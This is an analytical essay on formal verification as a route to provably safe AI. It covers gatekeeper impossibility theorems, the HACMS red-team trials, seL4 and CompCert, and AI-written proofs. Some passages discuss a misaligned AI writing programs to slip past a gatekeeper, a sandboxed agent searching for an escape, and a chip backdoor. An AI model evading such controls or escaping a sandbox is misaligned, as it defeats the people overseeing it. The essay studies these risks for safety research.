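A sequence could be dangerous because it encodes a virus, or because someone could insert it into human cells. Predicting every effect from first principles would mean simulating a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people would have to measure. In 2024, researchers at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre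 of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

Omohundro has replied to such criticism that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. He adds that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable design rules based on it. This is a good answer for the synthesiser itself, because its makers can choose valves, chips and software they know how to reason about. But whether a sequence is harmless depends on the human body, which nobody designed to be verifiable.

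A narrower specification avoids this problem. One of the easier tasks Dalrymple and colleagues list is building a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the rule is that the machine must never make a sequence that matches an entry on a list, the proof is mostly about comparing strings of letters. Such a machine could block smallpox but would miss a new virus not on the list.

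People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. For a self-driving car, this could mean assuming that a pedestrian might step out at any moment, at any speed up to a sprint. For a chatbot, however, the set would have to include everything a reader might do with an answer, so almost no answer could be proved harmless. Even a genuine photograph, for example, can mislead people if someone posts it with a false caption.

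Another objection is that a proof describes a design, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them matches it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. They propose protecting the factories and fitting machines with sensors that detect tampering, but this takes far more work and trust than checking a proof. Someone using an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

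A proof about a computer can leave out much of what could go wrong. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the landing system of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the Martian weather, the parachute or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

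Like Dougherty, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can prove much about the networks themselves. Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant to the real system. These limits are a problem for plans to certify a whole network in advance, but they matter less for a gatekeeper that checks each action, since the network can remain a black box. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing networks with ordinary code, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best.

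Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, and rejects only the idea that this could replace work on AI safety. Some people hope to build only AI tools and no agents. He thinks this would be unstable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

### Two impossibility theorems from 2026

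Two recent papers use mathematics to argue that no gatekeeper can recognise everything that is safe.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden operation. To admit a program, the gatekeeper needs finite evidence of its safety that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can admit every safe program without also admitting some unsafe ones.

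The proof uses programs of the form "run this computation, and if it ever finishes, open the safe". Such a program is safe only if the computation runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, anyone could find out whether a given computation ever finishes by running it while searching for a certificate, because eventually either the computation would finish or the search would find a certificate. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given computation finishes.

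Some of the programs that the gatekeeper can't certify are short. One could look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it found one. To certify this program, someone would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproven when Pérez-Acle wrote. Another program could search for a certificate of its own safety and open the safe if it found one. A gatekeeper that never makes mistakes can't certify this program, so the program searches forever and does no harm.

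With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation for the whole period. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. If one were, a program could run the gatekeeper on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted.

The main theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, and a programming language that can express any computation. It also requires the gatekeeper to admit every safe program, which nobody needs in practice. If a company wants a billing program and the AI's first version has no proof, the AI can write one that has a proof. Pérez-Acle allows for this in a further theorem. A gatekeeper can work if some checkable set contains every program it has to admit and none that it has to refuse. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system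 kernel, admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions. Running them for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. The difficult cases seem to be rare among random programs, but that offers little reassurance if a misaligned AI is writing the programs to get past the gatekeeper.

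*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) describes a limit on proving that an AI complies with a policy. Each case is represented as a piece of data x, consisting of the AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If a fixed proof system proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then for every sufficiently large n, the system can't prove "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" for any x.

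To see why, suppose the system could prove that some specific x needs a program longer than n bits, where n is a million. A short program could go through all the proofs, stop at the first one of this kind and output its x. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about 20 bits. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits long, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof that its output needs more than a million.

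Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but this does not follow. The theorem limits proofs that a case is complex, and a gatekeeper only needs a proof that the case complies. For example, under a policy that permits everything, every case is easy to prove compliant, however complex. So the theorem gives no reason to think that safe actions lack proofs of safety.

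Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case, as in proof-carrying code. Pérez-Acle's theorem still applies, because it allows certificates from any source. Proof-carrying code is workable despite this because the supplier searches for the proof and the recipient can refuse a safe program that comes without one.

### Applying the proposal only to software

The framework is much easier to apply to software, because the world model describes a computer, which people designed to follow exact rules, and the specification can often avoid words like "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to the newer language Rust. The new program must do the same as the old one and must not contain certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model in this example consists of the permitted inputs and a threat model. They also propose using AI to replace old software with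 verified versions.

Refusal is also less of a problem with software. A grid needs a backup controller as soon as the gatekeeper refuses a command, but an AI whose new program fails the check can usually try again while the old program keeps running. How often this is worthwhile depends on the resources needed to produce the proofs.

Proofs about software still depend on the hardware being trustworthy, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. Chips that stop working outside a permitted region would also need trustworthy location sensors.

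Power grids fall in between. Engineers designed most of the equipment and have good models of it, so a gatekeeper could calculate a useful bound on the risk, though the bound would depend on assumptions about weather and customers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists balancing the grid as a possible use. No one can yet prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless or that a chatbot's answer will never mislead anyone.

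Dalrymple and colleagues argued for starting with partial successes, such as provable cybersecurity and verified sensors. They expected these to be useful even if the most ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI turned out to be impossible.

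## What hand-verified systems achieved and what they cost

Small teams of specialists were proving real software correct by hand well before AI could help. Their projects are the best evidence of how well provable security works against skilled attackers, but verifying even fairly small programs took years of expert work.

### DARPA's attempt to build vehicles that hackers can't take over

Between 2012 and 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which used formal methods to protect vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes a threat model in which the attacker has all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicle. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them to hit many vehicles at once.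 It assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The vehicles included cars, a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly itself. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) first spent six weeks attacking the original versions and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team could take control of the quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight, and could have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere.

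Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the result was memory-safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message it received. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The red team again had six weeks and full access to the code, but could not disrupt the quadcopter remotely.

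The next test was more realistic, because a manufacturer can rarely replace all of a vehicle's software. Engineers added an unverified copy of the Linux operating system, running camera software, to the computer that handled commands from the ground. They isolated Linux from the critical code using seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system core reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. The red team received administrator access to Linux, as if it had already broken in. Over six weeks it wrecked the camera software but could not get out of Linux or affect the flight of either aircraft. Kathleen Fisher told Quanta Magazine (2016) that the result made DARPA realise "we can actually use this technology in systems we care about".

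In February 2017, DARPA's contractors were confident enough to launch a cyberattack on a Little Bird helicopter in flight with a safety pilot on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by some of seL4's developers, reports that malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick took over some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

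The defence relied on isolation. In seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a "capability", a record of what the program may do with a particular object. On the quadcopter, Linux could send messages to a small cryptography component, and only that component could pass commands to the flight computer. It forwarded only commands that carried the ground station's authentication. Attackers who controlled Linux could send false camera data, but they had no capability that let them change the flight software or send it commands.

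An AI agent in a sandbox would start from a similar position, free to run any code inside its own compartment. It might also search for a way out for much longer than six weeks.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird helicopter, and they kept much of the old software. They first ran all the mission software in one virtual machine on seL4, a step that added no security by itself. They then split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

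Much of the helicopter's software remained unverified. Linux and the camera software had no proofs, and the network component was ordinary C code. The rewritten mission software was free of memory errors, but nobody had proved that it always did the right thing. The final step, from theorems about seL4 to the claim that an attacker could not hijack the aircraft, was an informal argument.

The red team's final report, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many kinds of attack, but lists weaknesses that remained. An aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. The testers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. The vehicles' communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme, still had flaws, and non-experts sometimes overestimated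 what their tools guaranteed. HACMS is therefore good evidence that verified isolation can withstand skilled attackers for six weeks, but weaker evidence that anyone had secured a whole vehicle.

### What the seL4 and CompCert proofs cover

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Its central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the code does only what its specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows and several other common kinds of bug. Its developers have also proved, for some processors and configurations, that:

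- the machine code behaves as the C code does, so users don't have to trust the compiler;
- a program can't change data without permission;
- a program can't stop others from using the resources they are entitled to;
- a program can't learn another program's data without permission.

The last theorem does not cover timing, so a program may still be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, or pass one on by varying its own speed. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on proofs about timing, and on proofs for a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once. The existing proofs also assume that seL4 starts up correctly and that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory directly.

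According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they finished that proof in 2009. They have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including its boot code. The developers are judging their own work, but independent tests of CompCert found much the same pattern.

CompCert is a compiler for C. Its main theorem is that the machine code it produces behaves the same way as the original program. The theorem does not cover whether the original program was secure, so a buffer overflow in the source can remain in the correctly compiled code. CompCert also accepts only a subset of C, although a large one that the aviation industry uses.

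In 2011, John Regehr's team reported 325 bugs that it had found in C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that had no proof at the time and in the model of the hardware. But after spending about six years of processor time on CompCert, the team had found no bugs in its verified middle stages, while every other compiler it tested had bugs in those stages.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on the kernel itself and nine on methods and tools. Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, estimates the original proof would fill 3,500 printed pages. The team thought writing and verifying a similar kernel again would take about eight person-years. For CompCert, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives six person-years, while Fisher and colleagues give three for the program and proof together.

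Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took less effort. A compiler's correct behavior is easy to state, whereas a full description of a microkernel's is long. A compiler also works in separate stages, each of which can have its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

### Where verified systems still failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages are lost or a machine crashes. The rules for keeping them consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly. The team searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, but none in the verified implementations of those rules.

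Eleven of the bugs were in or around the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was on the disk, so a crash at that moment lost the data. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands, so a user could include a line break in one command and the server would carry out the text after it as a second command.

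One of the 11 occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory and crashed the server. The proof had left out the function's memory use, much as the textbook proof of binary search left out the limit on integer size.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program if the operating system interrupted them with a signal.

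The other two were in specifications. IronFleet's code ignored duplicate requests, which matters when a request makes a payment, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider this protection part of what they had promised.

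In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues looked for bad specifications. One of their methods makes a specification slightly stricter and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, the code does more than the original specification required, and a person should check whether the original was too weak. With this and other methods, they found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems.

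One of the six was an Amazon encryption library. Its specification would have accepted an encryption function that always returned a single zero byte. The code appeared correct, but a programmer could later have broken it without causing the proof to fail.

The specification of a blockchain protocol had two errors that hid one another. It wrongly prevented an attacker from forwarding certain signed data, but it also let the attacker use honest participants' signatures without having received them. The safety proof passed with both errors present, but failed when Goldweber and colleagues removed the unrealistic restriction on forwarding.

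Weak specifications have also affected software in use. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) that could have let someone spend the same money twice. The proof had passed because part of the specification was vacuous, meaning it held no matter what the code did.

These failures fall into different parts of the trusted base:

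| Part of the trusted base | Failures |
|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet's duplicate requests; the Amazon library's zero byte; the smart contract; the HACMS aircraft that left its area |
| Model of the machine, and unverified code that has to match it | The 11 shim-layer bugs; CompCert's early bugs; the HACMS ground vehicle's braking |
| Proof checker and other tools | Three bugs in verification tools; HACMS tools that users misunderstood |
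| Hardware | None, because HACMS and Fonseca and colleagues did not examine it |

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are a small sample, but the interfaces where they occurred typically had only a few hundred lines of code, few enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for such code that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs.

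### How the cost grows with the size of a program

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposes a rough model for the cost of verifying a larger program. Suppose a reference project with L lines of code took P person-years to verify, and AI makes the work s times faster. A program with n lines would then take

P × (n/L)² ÷ s person-years.

The evidence that proof effort grows roughly with the square of code size comes from a few studies, including some of seL4. They found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, that proof length grows with the square of specification length, and that specification length grows roughly in proportion to code size. A program ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as much work to verify.

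With seL4 as the reference, L is 10,000 and P is 20. A program of 100,000 lines would take 20 × 10² = 2,000 person-years by hand, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. Even then, 40 people would need five years, provided they could divide the work perfectly. The same calculation gives these figures for some widely used software:

| Software | Lines of code | Person-years by hand | With a tenfold speed-up |
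|---|---|---|---|
| zlib, a compression library | 55,000 | 605 | about 60 |
| KVM, a hypervisor | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| SQLite, a database | 156,000 | about 4,900 | about 490 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million |

Verifying Linux by hand would take more than 300 million person-years, or over ten years of work by all of the world's roughly 30 million software developers. Using the seL4 team's figure of eight person-years for a repeat project only reduces the total to 128 million person-years. A 2008 estimate put the effort of writing the Linux kernel at 7,500 person-years. To bring the first total down to that level, AI would have to make verification about 43,000 times faster. Because the effort grows with the square of a program's length, a hundredfold speed-up makes it possible to verify a program only ten times as long with the same effort.

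These estimates are much less certain than they look, because they rest on one reference project and cover the effort of writing proofs but not specifications. The model also does poorly on some of the other projects Fisher and colleagues list. It comes close for a 2,000-line hypervisor, predicting 0.8 person-years for work that took one. But for a 100-line program that checks whether code is safe to run in a browser, it predicts less than a day. The proof had 10,000 lines and took somewhat under two person-years, probably because it also required a description of how the processor behaves.

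The model may overestimate the effort needed to verify large programs that can be divided into independent parts. If Linux consisted of 4,000 separate pieces the size of seL4, verifying each one would take 20 person-years, or 80,000 in total instead of 320 million. Linux isn't built that way, but CompCert's stages show that some programs are. The HACMS engineers saved even more effort by isolating most of the code instead of verifying it. Some advice to funders depends on the model, but AI-written proofs have since given further reasons to doubt it.

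### Why people often didn't use verified code

A finished proof does not guarantee that anyone will use the program. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. Few people adopted it, and the unverified OpenSSL remained far more popular.

One obstacle to adopting miTLS was its interface. Programs use a library by calling its functions, and miTLS offers different functions from OpenSSL, so anyone who wanted to switch would have had to rewrite their own software. Firefox did adopt a smaller part of the project, the cryptography library HACL*. Its code was still a problem because a tool had generated it. Such code may not follow an organisation's conventions for names, comments and layout, and the programmers who maintain it may find it hard to read.

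Verified code can also be slower. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimisation level. Sending a message through seL4 takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 in a similar unverified kernel. Fisher and colleagues explain that each optimisation needs its own proof, so researchers tend to stop optimising once a program is fast enough. Some verified programs are at least as fast as unverified alternatives, and engineers at Amazon found that verification gave them confidence to try more aggressive optimisations.

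A proof also has to be updated when programmers change the software. In *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that they kept seL4's proofs up to date for almost a decade as the kernel evolved. One early change affected less than 5% of seL4's code, but updating the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort, because the change broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on.

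Few people can do this work. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. Less demanding methods have spread more easily. Facebook's Infer tool usually checks a programmer's changes in under ten minutes, though it can rule out only a few kinds of bug. At Amazon, a developer persuaded colleagues to try a design-checking method by calling it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and avoiding the words "formal methods".

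Even a proof that is worth its cost may go unfunded, because each user of a shared library such as OpenSSL can wait for someone else to pay. Software makers also rarely have to pay for the damage their bugs cause. Fisher and colleagues argue that legal liability could make verification a good investment in some industries. DARPA hoped to create demand by having military contracts require proofs. Companies would then have had to learn the techniques, and could have used them for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

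## Experiments in which AI writes the proofs

AI took over the writing of proofs gradually. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early trial by Galois, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code completed many complex steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager". In July 2025, the blockchain developer Category Labs chose not to use agents because they were still poor at such work. The company spent four person-weeks proving that, in a model of its system, every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. It later wrote that agents could probably do more than 95% of that proof.

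Paraskevopoulou made a more direct comparison by having Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one stage of a verified compiler called CertiRocq. Claude took 94.5 hours and wrote about 6,000 lines, guided by a person who wrote none of the proof. Human experts had spent several months proving a closely related stage correct, in 4,200 lines. If "several months" means three months of full-time work, or about 480 hours, Claude was about five times as fast. The comparison may favor Claude, because it had the experts' proof as a template.

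These projects all began with something an expert had chosen to verify. The authors of most software never planned for proofs at all.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the start-up Theorem, studied ordinary software of that kind. The researchers used 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source code.

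Libraries in OSS-Fuzz come with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions, for instance by asking an XML library to read the bytes as an XML file. It already implies a specification, because the program shouldn't crash whatever the bytes are. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains how the researchers used this. In outline:

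1. A compiler turns the library and its fuzz test into one program, B, in machine code for RISC-V processors.
2. A tool converts the fuzz test into a formal statement about B.
3. Claude looks for a proof of the statement in Rocq.
4. Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects the result.

The statement is roughly "for every input x smaller than 64 MB, B exits normally when it runs on x". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines "normally" as without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if something is wrong). The fuzzers that found the bug in Lean's runtime tried about 106 million inputs, a nine-digit number, while the number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

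Claude proved statements of this kind for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but 239 proofs of around 600,000 lines each would come to 143 million, which is much closer to OpenNET's figure.

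The researchers reasoned about the libraries' machine code, even though the source code is far shorter. This meant that nobody had to rewrite a library in a language designed for proofs. It also meant that the proof didn't rely on the compiler being correct, since the theorem is about the compiler's output. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a model of a processor can be simpler than a model of a programming language. The same processor model works for programs written in any language.

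RISC-V was a convenient choice because its instructions are much simpler than those of the x86 processors in most laptops and servers. But few people run these libraries on RISC-V, and the theorem does not cover an x86 version of the same library, because its machine code is different. Most mistakes in the source code would show up in both versions, so the RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the x86 version.

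As with TimSort, the attempt to prove the code correct also exposed bugs. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML. Press reports describe a further trial with seven planted bugs, in which random testing missed five and the proof attempts missed none. That perfect score is expected, because nobody can validly prove that a program never crashes if it crashes on some permitted input, unless the checker or the model of the machine is wrong. Random testing's five misses are more informative, though seven bugs are a small sample and the result depends heavily on how hard they were to hit at random.

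### Why "does not crash" is a weak promise

Besides crashes, the no-crash property rules out memory-safety bugs and, by the same argument as for the server reporting temperatures, any input that lets an attacker run code of their choosing.

A theorem that a program never crashes can be true even if the program is full of logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. For example, a JSON library that read every file as an empty list would never crash, and neither would a login system that accepted any password. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

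The theorem is also limited in ways that a buyer might not notice. It covers the functions a fuzz test calls, in the order the test calls them, and an application may use the library differently. The size limit matters too. Bentley's binary search went wrong only on lists of a billion items or more, which would take up several gigabytes, so a bug like his could survive a proof about inputs under 64 MB. (The bug in Lean's runtime needed only a tiny file, so the limit would not have excluded that one.)

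Each proof covers a program that runs a single thread, or sequence of instructions. Much real software runs several threads at once, which can interfere with each other when they change the same data. According to OpenNET, the proofs also leave out hardware faults and dynamic linking, where a program loads shared libraries as it starts. The proofs use a model of Linux and assume that the real Linux responds to a program's requests as the model does.

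Two smaller parts of the study addressed more than crashes. Claude proved that the version of zlib in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter behaves the same way as CPython, the standard one.

In the Python project, a proof can only compare the new interpreter with a formal description of CPython, and that description might be wrong. So the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining 850 or so disagreements were all known edge cases. This is reassuring, but testing doesn't prove that the two interpreters always behave the same way.

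Keles expected AI to make formal verification mainstream and thinks it now has, but he still isn't filled with confidence when he hears that someone has "formally verified" a system. People use the phrase for very different claims, including weaker ones such as "this fuzz test can't crash the library."

### x86 programs and Signal's encryption

Leip's post, from the security company Zellic, reports a proof for x86 processors, which the October study left out. Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026, using leading AI models guided by human experts. By 30 October they had a Lean proof that covers an x86 program running under Linux, from when the operating system starts it until it exits. They believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

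The main obstacle was glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which does a lot of preparation before a program's own code begins. At this stage, a plain C program on x86 executes about ten times as many different instructions as one on RISC-V with musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. Each jump in the code can also add another path for the proof to cover. In musl, the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions, four of them jumps, while the glibc version in Zellic's proof has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

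Zellic's theorem holds only under narrow conditions. It assumes the processor model in Zellic's test machine, because glibc chooses different versions of its functions for different processors. It also assumes that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside interferes. The theorem requires every run that reaches the program's own code to end in a specified way, but it allows the program to crash during glibc's preparation, as long as it doesn't do certain other things first, such as print something it shouldn't. Zellic designed its framework to be reusable, but a theorem about one program under these conditions is far from a method for securing x86 software in general.

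Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious property. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. They worked on machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones. Their theorems are about what an attacker can learn or fake:

- handshake secrecy, meaning that outsiders can't learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation;
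- authentication, meaning that an attacker can't pose as one of them;
- forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages;
- post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become private again after a theft of keys.

A library that sent every message unencrypted would pass a no-crash test but fail the first of these. Researchers had already proved such properties about protocols on paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

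AlphaProof Code separates the writing of specifications from the writing of proofs. One AI agent drafts the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and Lean's kernel checks each proof against the specification that people approved. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust the specifications and the model of the processor, which total about 26,000 lines.

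AI has also helped to verify a proof checker. Linux's eBPF verifier could admit more safe programs if each program came with its own proof, as in proof-carrying code. The operating system would then need a proof checker, and a bug in it could let a malicious program in. *Keel* (2026) describes a replacement for an existing checker, with Lean proofs that it is logically sound, has no memory leaks, and uses time and memory at most proportional to the proof's size. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped to write the Lean proofs. They also found bugs in the existing checker by comparing its C code with the specification, and the researchers confirmed each bug separately.

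### What has become cheap

A rough model for hand-written proofs assumes that effort grows with the square of a program's length. *SafeJIT* (2026) allows a test of this within one project, a verified engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. Between its first version and a later one, the C code grew about 1.5-fold and the proofs 2.5-fold, fairly close to the 2.2-fold or so that a square law predicts. However, the new code consisted of optimisations, which were unusually hard to verify, so the difficulty of the code may have contributed as much to the extra proof as its size did.

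Across projects, the law does very badly:

| Program | Lines of C | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 10,000 | about 210,000 | about 21 |
| SafeJIT, first version | 4,400 | 194,000 | about 45 |
| SafeJIT, later version | 6,500 | 485,000 | about 75 |
| cJSON, by Claude | 391 | about 630,000 | about 1,600 |

The seL4 figure is based on an assumed 60 lines for each of the proof's 3,500 printed pages. The figures for cJSON, a small library that reads JSON data, come from press reports on the October study.

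If proof length grew with the square of code length, scaling down from seL4 would give cJSON a proof of about 320 lines. Claude's proof was about 2,000 times as long, partly because the theorem is about machine code and the compiled program also contains parts of the C library. AI also has little reason to keep a proof short.

At the seL4 team's pace of around 10,500 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken about 17,000 person-years. People would have found much shorter proofs, so this isn't a realistic estimate of the labour saved, but it does show that the length of a proof is no longer a good guide to how many people a project needs. The square law may still affect computing costs. If it holds for machine code, a program with 180,000 instructions would need 60 million lines of proof, a third of the October study's output.

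Checking can also be slow. For SafeJIT, analysing one function can involve many steps of 5 to 25 seconds each. The developers compiled each part of their code generator as a separate function so that when one changes, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof.

The work of writing and checking specifications has not fallen in the same way. The October study could cover 239 entry points because they all needed nearly the same specification, and the fuzz tests supplied the details. For Signal, people had to approve thousands of lines. A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read all 26,000 trusted lines once. Some of that work is reusable, since the model of the processor would serve for other programs too.

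The cost formula doesn't account for this work. A funder who used it today would overestimate the human effort needed to show that a library doesn't crash, and might still underestimate the effort needed to specify what an office chat program should do.

### People still have to check the question

Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes in detail how people spent their time on one such project. The company Succinct had designed VEIL, a tool that lets a computer prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing private data. VEIL's security depended on 30 pages of mathematics that no outside expert had reviewed, so Succinct asked Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalise the main theorems in Lean.

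Formalising a proof often takes experts ten times as long as writing it on paper. Using Claude, Succinct spent only one to two times as long as it had spent on the paper. Claude wrote the proofs largely by itself. The work also revealed that one protocol's privacy guarantee was slightly weaker than the paper had claimed, though this did not affect the protocol's practical use.

Most of the human effort went into the trusted base, which here meant the definitions and theorem statements. Claude wrote these in a way that was hard to read, which matters because a person has to check every line. It couldn't find a good way to formalise an "interactive protocol", so people designed that part. It also made mistakes that were easy to overlook, such as confusing statements of the form "for every lock there is a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every lock". In other places it gave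 the imagined attacker less information than a real one would have, so the theorem would have covered only weak attackers.

Dalal recommends writing the trusted base by hand and using AI only for the proofs. He also recommends building a tool early on that displays each formal statement beside its English version, because his team found most of the problems only after it had one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, divide such problems into mismatches between the formal model and the code, and mismatches between the specification and what people want. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it has an interest in the conclusion that experts are still necessary, but they also cite independent studies.

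The SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Gemini made a similar mistake with the broken insertion sort, when it tested a program it had written itself. Across the leading AI systems, the formal models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the real code.

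Proofs about machine code largely avoid this mismatch, because they start from the bytes that the processor runs. For proofs about source code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program into a formal language by fixed rules, ideally with a proof that the rules are right. If a rule is wrong, fixing it corrects every translation that used it. A method that takes less work is to run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results, as the October study did for Python.

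A wrong specification is harder to detect automatically. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus take from another benchmark, FaithformBench, an AI had to formalise this faulty step:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

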